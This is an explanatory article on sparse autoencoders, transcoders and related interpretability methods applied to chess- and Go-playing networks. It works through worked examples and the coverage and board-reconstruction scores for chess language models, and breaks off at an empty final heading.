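# Sparse dictionary features in chess- and Go-playing transformers and value networks

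## What do chess and Go networks compute, and what is a sparse dictionary?

A neural network that plays chess or Go takes in a position, passes it through a stack of layers and usually outputs a probability for each move, often along with an estimate of who will win. The layers in between produce long lists of numbers, called activation vectors, and no programmer decided what any of the numbers should stand for. Sparse dictionary methods are meant to make these vectors easier to interpret. A small second network learns to express each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a stock of thousands, in the hope that each feature will match one thing a player would recognise, such as a pinned bishop.

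Researchers developed these methods mainly on language models. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) gave a good reason to apply them to board games. Nobody has a list of the correct features of English text to check results against, but a program can check whether a knight stands on f3. They call a yes-or-no fact like this a board-state property.

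### Three kinds of network

The simplest network to describe is a language model trained only on game records. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two of them on 16 million human games from the chess website Lichess. The input is the game so far in ordinary notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), one character at a time, and the output is a probability for each of 32 possible next characters. Nobody gave the models the rules or a picture of the board. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, produced a legal move 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the lowest level of Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. The 8-layer model produced a legal move 99.6% of the time and won 46% of its games. Memorized games do not explain these results, because in a sample of 100 games, none still matched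 a training game by the tenth turn. A model of this kind has no output for who is winning, so anything it computes about the position shows only in the characters it predicts.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program of 2017, set the pattern for networks built to win. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) writes its network as one function with two outputs,

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(\mathbf{z}^0),$$

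where $\mathbf{z}^0$ encodes the position. The policy head gives $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each move. The value head gives $v$, the expected result on a scale from +1 for a win through 0 for a draw to −1 for a loss. Training starts from random weights. The program plays against itself, with a search helping to choose each move, and the network learns to predict both the search's preferences among the moves and the final result. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) spells out the loss for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's forerunner in Go: squared error on the value, plus cross-entropy between the policy and the search's choice, plus a penalty on large weights. Both heads sit on the same body of layers. A feature in that body can therefore feed either head, or both, or neither.

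Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is the open-source re-creation of AlphaZero for chess, and KataGo is an open-source Go program with a similar overall design. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) studies a Leela network that outputs its value as three probabilities, for win, draw and loss, and has another head that estimates how many moves remain. Subtracting the loss probability from the win probability gives a single number. For example, 50% win, 30% draw and 20% loss gives +0.3. This number doesn't distinguish a certain draw from a 50% chance each of winning and losing, since both give 0.

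The two heads can also use the output of the network's body differently. Recent Leela networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models, and treat each of the 64 squares as one token with its own vector. The policy head scores a move from the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. In *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the value head averages the final vectors of all 64 squares and passes the average through two small layers to the three outcomes. So a change on one square in the last layer can reach a move's score at full strength, while the value head receives a sixty-fourth of it, before normalisation.

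The Maia networks are instead trained to predict the move a human would play, mistakes included. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained on Lichess blitz games from 2023 to 2025, takes both players' ratings as input along with the position. It predicts the human's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for its predecessor, Maia-2, on the same test set. Maia-3 also has a value head, which is trained to predict the result of the game between those two humans. A position that is lost against an engine may have a decent value between two beginners, because one of them will probably blunder the advantage back. A position's value therefore depends on how the game is assumed to continue, which is by engine self-play for Leela and by human blitz play for Maia-3.

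### Search, and why the studies leave it out

In a full engine the network does not choose the move alone. It guides a tree search. The program walks down the tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and passes the resulting value back up to every move on the path. Then it starts again from the top. At each step down it takes the move $a$ with the largest score

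$$U_a = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a},$$

in a shortened form of Poupart's notation. $Q_a$ is the average value found so far beneath the move, $P_a$ is the policy's probability for it, and $c$ is a constant. $n_a$ counts the visits to this move, and $N$ the visits to all the moves from the position together. Say the search has made 100 visits from a position. An untried move with a policy probability of 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.3 × 10 / 1 = 3 times $c$. With nine of those visits to its name the bonus is down to 0.3 times $c$, and $Q_a$ has to carry the move. The policy mostly governs the early visits, and the value the later ones.

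The dictionary studies don't use this machinery. They analyse the network's activations in a single pass, so "evaluation" here means the value from that pass, before any search. The networks still play well without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) puts the rating of Leela's policy alone above 2600 on Lichess. Monroe and colleagues tested their own Leela network on a set of puzzles. Playing the policy's top move solved 93.5% of them. Trying every legal move and keeping the one with the best resulting value solved 97.2%, but took about twenty times the computation. This is not quite a direct comparison of the two heads, because the value method runs the network on the position one move later.

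### Superposition

Inside a transformer every token has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions. With the token indices left out:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

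The attention heads move information between tokens, which in Leela are the squares of the board. The MLP is a feed-forward layer of neurons that processes each token separately.

Interpreting such a network one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Neurons in Leela seem no easier to interpret. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026), three chess players rated how consistent each unit's activations looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. Neurons averaged 2.05, and features from a sparse dictionary of the MLP layers averaged 4.15.

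The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, along the direction next to it. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more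 features.

Chess has 768 board-state properties (12 piece types on 64 squares), or 736 without pawns on the first and last ranks, where they can never stand. Both counts exceed the 512 dimensions of the residual stream in Karvonen's language models. At most 32 of these properties hold at any moment, one for each piece on the board, so they are sparse, as superposition requires. The comparison illustrates superposition but does not prove it, because the properties depend on one another (a square holds only one piece).

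A neuron can respond to several unrelated inputs even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four inputs, A to D, that never occur together and are each followed by a different token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires only for A, but falls to ln 2, about 0.69, if it fires for either A or B.

Recent work has also weakened the case against neurons, at least for text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public dictionaries for language models and found that in late layers, roughly half of the feature activity came from features that closely copy a single neuron. A neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as a dictionary feature's, but its weaker ones mixed unrelated topics. The players' ratings suggest a wider gap between neurons and dictionary features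 in Leela, though there were only three raters.

### The sparse autoencoder, with an example by hand

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, and Karvonen and colleagues after them for chess,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector with $d$ entries. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code $f$ has one entry per feature, normally many more than $d$, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. The terms $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets. Training minimises

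$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1 ,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations. The second term makes the code sparse. The columns of $W_d$ must keep length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the activations, lengthen the columns to match, and dodge the penalty.

Take a two-dimensional activation and three features with the directions

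$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.6,\,0.8), \quad d_3 = (-0.6,\,-0.8).$$

In this example, the decoder's three vectors stand for "a knight is on f3", "White is in check" and "the queens are off the board". The offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same three vectors, so a feature's activation is the dot product of $x$ with its direction, or zero if that product is negative.

Suppose first that only the knight feature is present, at strength 2. Then $x = (2, 0)$ and the three dot products are 2, −1.2 and −1.2. ReLU sets the two negative products to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.2. An activation of 1.95 would give a slightly lower loss of 0.1975, with 0.0025 from the error and 0.195 from the penalty. The penalty thus pulls activations below their true size, an effect known as shrinkage.

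Now put White in check as well, at strength 1. The vector becomes $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.4,\,0.8)$, with dot products 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48. The code is (1.4, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.4, 0). The knight has come out too weak and the check has vanished, although the dictionary contains an exact answer, (2, 1, 0). The squared error is 0.64 out of a squared length of 2.6. So the SAE reproduces about 75% of the vector by the usual kind of score and loses one of the two facts in it. Over a whole dataset that score is the explained variance,

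$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation.

A more elaborate encoder could find (2, 1, 0). Bricken and colleagues kept the simple one partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a fixed budget:

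$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. It has no penalty to shrink the activations, so with $k = 1$ the first vector in the example gets its full activation of 2. With $k = 2$, the second vector would keep an activation of −0.2 for the check. A negative activation makes little sense here, so *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies a ReLU before the selection. The budget $k$ is also the same for every input. The dictionaries that Lin and colleagues trained on Leela use 30 active features out of 16,384 for every square, whether it holds a king under attack or is empty.

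A dictionary needs more than low reconstruction error to be useful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own entry, but it would explain nothing. In chess, features can also be compared with properties of the board state, and Karvonen and colleagues built two scores that do this, coverage and board reconstruction.

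### Transcoders and Lorsa

An SAE describes a stored state. It takes in a vector and gives the same vector back, and how the network arrived at that vector does not enter into it. A transcoder has almost the same parts and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \quad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}, \quad \mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

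The chess version by Lin and colleagues uses TopK in place of the ReLU and the penalty.

What one gains is a way to follow features from layer to layer. As Dunefsky and colleagues show, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in an early layer to feature $j$ in a later one, on the same token, is

$$z_i \,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that the first feature writes and $e_j$ the direction that the second one reads. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights. One can therefore ask whether a feature for "an enemy knight stands here" feeds a later feature for "a capture is possible here" in general, before looking at a single game. A cross-layer transcoder goes further and lets one feature write to several later layers. Monroe and colleagues trained one on Maia-3.

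None of this touches attention, and attention is how the squares exchange information. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, fills the gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, designed it because attention heads seem to suffer from the same crowding as neurons, with one head doing several jobs and one job spread over several heads. Lorsa replaces a layer's few heads with thousands of very simple ones, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The activation of head $h$ at token $i$, and the output there, are

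$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h \,\big(w_V^h \cdot x_j\big), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{TopK}} z_i^h\, w_O^h .$$

$A_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, computed as in ordinary attention. The head reads along the direction $w_V^h$ and writes along $w_O^h$. Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations at a token contribute, and training minimises the squared difference from the real attention layer's output. Because the activation is a sum over tokens, each Lorsa feature's activation can be broken down by the squares that contributed to it. For example, a feature may be active on h7 because of a bishop on d3.

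Transcoders and Lorsa imitate a step of computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs the step's result. The imitation may produce the right output through a different computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how an MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in the input, and found that the two agreed mainly on the features that copy single neurons. They studied text models, but the same caution applies to any substitute layer trained only to match the original layer's outputs.

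### Probes, steering, ablation and patching

A feature may fire whenever a white pawn stands on c2 and still have no influence on the network's next move. Four techniques help distinguish what activates a feature from what the feature affects, and the c2 pawn can illustrate all four.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads an activation vector and predicts a label. Karvonen trained one for each square of the chessboard, to predict from 512 numbers inside the language model which of the twelve pieces was there, or whether the square was empty. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The same probes on an untrained network reached about 75%, because much of a chessboard is easy to guess. The trained model therefore carries information such as whether a pawn is on c2, but a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

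Steering adds a multiple of a direction $p$ to the vector $x$, giving $x' = x + \alpha p$, and lets the rest of the network run. Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" without altering the game record. If the model relies on that direction, it should then play as though the pawn were gone. The test covered 5,000 positions, and each time the piece erased in this way was one the model had been about to move. With the intervention, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with 40.5% without the intervention. In the c2 example, the subtraction also made the model's representation of its other pawns less distinct.

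Ablation removes a feature's contribution. Given a dictionary with a feature for the c2 pawn, one subtracts that feature's activation times its direction and runs the remaining layers. Lin and colleagues treat ablation as a case of steering, with the formula

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,(a\,W_i),$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation and $W_i$ its direction. Setting $\alpha = -1$ ablates the feature. Setting $\alpha = -2$ is a stronger act than removal, because it leaves the feature's contribution at its old size with the sign reversed. How much an ablation really removes depends on the dictionary. In the example by hand, subtracting $1.4\,d_1$ from (1.4, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), which equals $0.6\,d_1 + d_2$, so nearly a third of the knight is still there. An ablation with little effect is for this reason weak evidence that a feature does not matter, all the more so if other layers hold copies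 of the same information.

Activation patching replaces a vector in one run of a network with the corresponding vector from another run. For example, we could give the language model a second record in which the c2 pawn has left the board, save the vector at some layer, and insert it at the same place in the first run. If the predicted move changes, that vector held something necessary that differs between the two games. Jenner and colleagues did this to Leela, square by square, on hard puzzles. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the board that disrupted Leela's choice but barely affected a weaker network's. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares cut the log odds by 0.55 on average.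 This kind of patching swaps everything on a square at once, so it shows where the information is but not what it is. Dictionary features might describe that information.

### The activation, the move and the value

Features can be faithful in more than one sense. One is that their sum is close to the original activation vector, which explained variance measures. In the two-dimensional example, the reconstruction explained 75% of the variance but lost the information about the check. Whether that loss matters depends on how later layers use that information.

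Features can also be faithful to the network's choice of move. Researchers usually measure this by steering or ablating a feature and recording the change in a move's probability, and Lin and colleagues base their whole analysis of Leela on this measure. How well features reconstruct a layer does not determine how faithful they are to the move. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's text models, the strongest neuron activations, after a small trained correction, reconstructed a layer worse than transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better.

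Faithfulness to the value has to be tested separately from faithfulness to the policy, and only in networks with a value head, which the chess language models lack. Evidence about moves does not carry over to values. In a position with two different mates in one, a feature that tips the choice between them could swing the policy from 90–10 to 10–90 while the value stays at +1. In a position with a single legal move, the policy must give that move 100% whatever the features are, but the value still depends on whether White is a queen ahead. It is also not enough to show that a feature correlates with the value. Lin and colleagues report a feature in Leela's layer 14 that tends to fire on squares across the board when the predicted value is above 0.8. It may contribute to the evaluation or be a by-product of it, and finding out requires changing the feature and recording how the value head's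 output responds.

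## Which board and tactical features do dictionaries find in chess language models?

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on one chess language model to test whether the resulting dictionaries would capture facts that matter to a chess player. Sparse autoencoders train without labels, whereas a probe can only find the properties its maker chose to label. Some dictionary features detect, with few mistakes, that the player to move is in check or that an en passant capture is available. The dictionaries also captured the positions of the pieces, though often as combinations of several pieces. They barely captured pins and forks.

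The model is the smaller of Karvonen's two and has 8 layers. Karvonen and colleagues report that 99.8% of its moves are legal, slightly above the main figure in Karvonen's own paper. The dictionaries are trained on the residual stream after the sixth layer, because probes for the board are most accurate there. Each dictionary has either 4,096 or 8,192 features. Training each one on 300 million activation vectors takes less than a day on a single graphics processor.

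Scoring uses only the full stop after a move number, as in "12." At that point it is White's turn and no move is half written. Partway through a move such as "Nf3", the board has no definite state, and some characters carry little information about it. The restriction also removes an ambiguity about colour, since the interpretable features typically describe the position from the perspective of the player to move ("my king", not "the white king"). One feature fires for a knight on e7 when White is to move and for a knight on e2 when Black is. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it represents an enemy knight on the e-file, one square in front of the enemy's back rank. At the scored characters, where White is always to move, it fires for a black knight on e7.

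### The list of properties

Scoring a dictionary automatically requires a list of board-state properties, and Karvonen and colleagues drew up two lists. The longer one has 768 properties, each of which is the presence of a particular piece on a particular square.

The other list has 14 concepts from tactics and strategy. Twelve are yes-or-no facts about the player to move. Six of these are whether the player is in check, could give check, has a queen, has both bishops, could capture the enemy queen or could capture en passant. Three more concern the right to castle, and the remaining three concern forks, pins and moves whose notation would be ambiguous. The last two concepts are the squares that the opponent threatens and the squares that the player can legally move to. Each counts as 64 properties, one per square, so the list has 140 properties in all. The team drew the concepts from its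 own knowledge of chess and from the earlier work on AlphaZero.

The definitions of "pin" and "fork" are narrower than a player might expect. A piece counts as pinned only if moving it would expose its own king. A knight that shields its queen does not count, though chess books would call it pinned. A fork counts only if it attacks major pieces (queens and rooks).

The scoring of the 768 piece facts leaves out pieces that are still on their starting squares, as well as empty squares. Leaving out the unmoved pieces matters because most pieces are still on their starting squares early in a game, so most of the board can be guessed from how far the transcript has got. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with a dictionary trained after the model's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Its board reconstruction score is 0.01 with the exclusion and 0.52 without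 it.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both metrics treat a feature as a yes-or-no detector. The feature is "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of the largest activation on record for it, and $t$ runs from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Precision is the share of "on" positions in which the property really holds. Recall is the share of the property's positions in which the feature is on. The F1 score combines the two:

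$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts correct detections, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses.

Coverage takes each property $g$ on a list $\mathcal{G}$, finds the single feature that detects it best, and averages those best scores:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g),$$

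with $\phi_{i,t}$ standing for feature $i$ switched on or off at threshold $t$. A dictionary scores 1 if every property has a perfect detector of its own. As printed, the formula lets each property pick its own threshold. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, applied the same scoring to Othello dictionaries and describe one threshold shared by all properties, which can only give an equal or lower score.

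Board reconstruction uses the whole dictionary at once. It first identifies, on a set of training games, all the properties that each feature detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On new games, it predicts that a property is true whenever any of its high-precision features is on. The final score is the F1 score between the predicted board and the real one, averaged over positions. Each feature is selected without regard to recall, so it may qualify even if it catches only a few of a property's positions.

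A small example shows how much the two metrics can differ. Suppose White has a knight on f3 in 200 of 1,000 positions. Dictionary A has one feature for this knight. The feature is on in 160 positions, and the knight is on f3 in 150 of them. Its precision is 150/160 (about 0.94), its recall is 150/200 (0.75), and its F1 is 300/360 (about 0.83). Dictionary B has four narrower features, each tied to a different opening. Each is on in 45 positions, with no overlap, and the knight is on f3 in all of them. Each feature therefore has perfect precision but a recall of only 45/200, so its F1 is 90/245 (about 0.37).

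This property contributes 0.83 to A's coverage and 0.37 to B's, but B scores higher on reconstruction. A's feature narrowly misses the 0.95 cut-off, so A's reconstruction never includes a knight on f3 and its score is zero. B's four features all meet the cut-off. Together they correctly identify the knight in 180 of the 200 positions with no false positives, for an F1 of 360/380, or about 0.95.

A single dictionary feature can indicate more than one piece. Karvonen's post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* gives the example of feature 172 in one dictionary. When this feature is active at all, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3 and a 79% chance of a black bishop on g4. The bishop's probability rises to 98% when the activation passes half its maximum, so above that threshold the feature indicates both pieces. The pattern is familiar to chess players: the bishop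 attacks the knight, often with White's queen behind it on d1.

Karvonen chose precision over recall partly because studies show that human experts remember realistic configurations of pieces well and random placements badly, and a network might also store the board in configurations. Earlier work on Othello required both precision and recall from each feature, and found detectors for only 33 of 192 square states. Karvonen calls the 0.95 precision threshold arbitrary, and errors can add up even when every feature meets it. If two features each fire in 100 positions, and are right in the same 95 but wrong in different ones, together they fire in 105 positions and are right in 95 of them, or 90%.

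### Pieces on squares

For the piece-on-square facts, the best scores are these:

| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Dictionaries on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A reconstruction score of 0.85 is roughly what someone would get by naming nine pieces, eight of them correctly, on a board with ten. Together, then, the features recover most of the board, but no single feature closely matches a typical fact about one piece on one square. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to features that represent configurations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. The per-concept breakdown in their appendix gives lower figures for the same class of facts, 0.41 and 0.67, presumably because the dictionaries or settings were different,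 but the order of the two metrics is the same.

The linear probes score 0.98, so the network represents nearly the whole board linearly, and missing information cannot explain why dictionaries stop at 0.85. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries don't capture everything in the model's representation. That is probably right, but some of the gap may come from the rule for reading the features. A combination of five active features could encode a fact even if none of them reaches 0.95 precision alone. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that other ways of recovering the board could give qualitatively different results.

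The untrained network has the same architecture with random weights, and its dictionaries are scored the same way. Its activations still depend on the characters in the transcript, so it would score well if the facts could be read almost directly from the text, or if any dictionary with thousands of features could match them by luck. It scores only 0.11 and 0.01. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the untrained network's file in *chess saes*, the public collection of these dictionaries, is labelled "standard", which suggests that it covers only the plainest of the four training methods, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

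A comparison with random weights cannot rule out that a trained network learns to copy a useful character forward through its layers, and that a dictionary then finds a feature for that character. For piece positions, the dictionary after the first layer helps address this possibility. That layer is trained and has access to the recent characters, but its dictionary scores only 0.01, which indicates that the later layers compute the positions of the pieces.

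Othello is a useful comparison because it is much simpler than chess. The Othello model has the same architecture, each of its tokens is a whole move, and its training games are random legal play. Its best dictionaries reach 0.95 on board reconstruction, clearly better than in chess, but only 0.52 on coverage. Cao and colleagues found that coverage is low because the scoring code ignores empty squares but still divides by all 192 square states instead of the remaining 128, so no Othello dictionary can score above 0.667. If the published 0.52 comes from the same calculation, it is about 78% of the maximum. The probe's 0.99 exceeds that maximum, so it must come from a different calculation. Because of this cap, coverage scores for the two games are not directly comparable.

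### Checks, pins and other tactics

The results for tactics and strategy vary much more. In this table, "untrained" again means dictionaries on the network with random weights, and each number is the best any dictionary achieved.

| Property | Probe | Coverage | Reconstruction | Coverage, untrained | Reconstruction, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
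| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Has castling rights | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Squares it can move to | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Ambiguous move notation | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
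| Could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Could capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Without its last two columns, the table would make the dictionaries look better than they are. Averaged over all 14 concepts, the best coverage is 0.70 on the trained network and 0.46 on the untrained one. For "has a queen", the scores are 0.96 and 0.93. Queens tend to leave the board as a game goes on, so a feature that only tracks the move number does nearly as well on this concept. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the high baselines in general to this kind of correlation with move number and to patterns in the notation, such as the characters for castling.

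Coverage for "could give check" is 0.54, barely above the 0.52 obtained with random weights. The random-weight score is probably this high because the property is common. A detector that is always on has perfect recall and a precision equal to the property's frequency $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, which is already 0.52 for a property that holds in 35% of positions. Coverage therefore has a floor above zero, and the floor is higher for common properties. En passant captures are so rarely available that a detector that is always on would score close to zero, which makes the rise from 0.06 to 0.90 for this property one of the most convincing results in the paper.

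The perfect score for check may not mean that the model tracks where the pieces are. In chess notation, a move that gives check usually ends with a plus sign, as in "Bxc3+", so the model can learn to detect that White is in check from a character written just before the full stop. The untrained network scores badly on check (even its probe gets 0.00), but that only shows that random weights don't carry the plus sign forward in a usable form. A trained network may well do so. En passant is harder to read off the text, because whether the capture is available depends on where the player's own pawns are, as well as on the opponent's last move.

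Dictionary features are worst at detecting threats and tactics that depend on several pieces. One feature that Karvonen and colleagues illustrate appears to detect an immediate threat by a rook against a queen, wherever the two stand. Another appears to respond to moves that block a diagonal check and so create a pin. These individual features were found by inspection, though, and the best detector for pins in general scores only 0.33. The probe also does poorly on pins and forks, scoring under 0.7, so it is hard to attribute the misses to the dictionaries.

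None of the 140 strategic properties indicates who is winning, or even who has more material, so the scores measure only the model's knowledge of the position and the rules.

### Do the scores need a dictionary at all?

Coverage and reconstruction can be computed for any set of units that switch on and off, including ordinary neurons. Karvonen's post reports that MLP neurons in this model reconstruct the board surprisingly well, though dictionaries do better. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, 2025) trained new chess models with wider layers on the same kind of data. Neurons reached a coverage of 0.53 in a model whose MLP layers were 16 times as wide as its residual stream, compared with 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 features on a model with the usual fourfold width.

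That comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because coverage picks the best unit for every property and the wide layer's 8,192 neurons give it twice as many candidates. Yang and colleagues also built a model that splits each MLP into eight parallel "experts" and runs only two of them for each character, with the neurons inside each expert mostly inactive. Its neurons scored 0.84 on board reconstruction, against 0.61 for a conventional model with the same number of active parameters. The 0.84 is nearly the same as the best score Karvonen and colleagues got from a dictionary. Board facts seem to become readable wherever a layer is wide and sparse enough, and an SAE is one way to get such a layer after the network has been trained.

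### Sparsity and reconstruction quality

Studies of ordinary language models usually judge a dictionary by two other numbers. One is $L_0$, the average number of active features. The other is loss recovered:

$$\frac{H_{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H_{*}$ its loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation vector, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace it. If the loss is 0.2 normally, 1.2 with zeros and 0.25 with the reconstruction, the dictionary recovers 95%.

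Allowing more active features (a higher $L_0$) makes the dictionary less sparse but improves the reconstruction, steeply at first and then hardly at all, so a plot of loss recovered against $L_0$ has an elbow. Karvonen and colleagues found the highest coverage and the best board reconstruction near that elbow, where the features also made the most sense on manual inspection. Too few active features cannot describe a board full of pieces, while too many leave the code hardly sparse. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that sparsity is lost early in a model this small, since an $L_0$ of 150 is already a large fraction of 512 dimensions. When they reran the chess scores, each type of dictionary tended to do best at an $L_0$ below 150.

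The board metrics and the usual metrics, $L_0$ and loss recovered, broadly favor the same range of dictionaries, but the board metrics also reveal differences that the usual ones miss. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features score equally well on $L_0$ and loss recovered, while the larger ones do better on both board metrics. Some of the gain in coverage may again come from having more candidate features. Board reconstruction can also vary widely among dictionaries of similar sparsity. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of Othello dictionary with the same number of features and an $L_0$ between 184 and 260, and their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94.

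Karvonen and colleagues used the metrics to test a training method of their own, p-annealing. The usual penalty, on the sum of the activations, is a crude measure of sparsity. Two features at strength 1 cost exactly as much as one feature at strength 2. What one would like to penalise is the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The compromise is to raise each activation to a power:

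$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s}.$$

The exponent at training step $s$, $p_s$, stays at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then falls steadily to 0.2. With $p = 0.2$, the penalty is 2 for the two features at strength 1 and about 1.15 for the single feature at strength 2, so training now favours the single feature. Starting with a small exponent works less well because the optimisation tends to get stuck in poor solutions. The coefficient $\lambda_s$ also changes, to keep the overall strength of the penalty steady as the exponent falls.

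P-annealing beat the constant penalty on the standard metrics and on coverage. It performed about as well as gated SAEs, which decide separately which features are active and how strongly, and which need 50% more computation per pass. P-annealing also reduced shrinkage about as much as gating did, though the chess reconstructions were only around 2% too small to begin with, compared with 20% in Othello.

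Later results make the choice of method look less important. Bussmann and colleagues, including Karvonen, tested plain, annealed, gated and TopK dictionaries on the chess model alongside their Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones must work without the larger ones. They found no significant difference between the methods on either board metric, and the peak scores were fairly close. Matryoshka dictionaries did slightly worse than the rest when many features were active. So p-annealing may well improve a dictionary at a given setting, but the other methods reach about the same peak scores after a search over settings.

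### What a low score can mean

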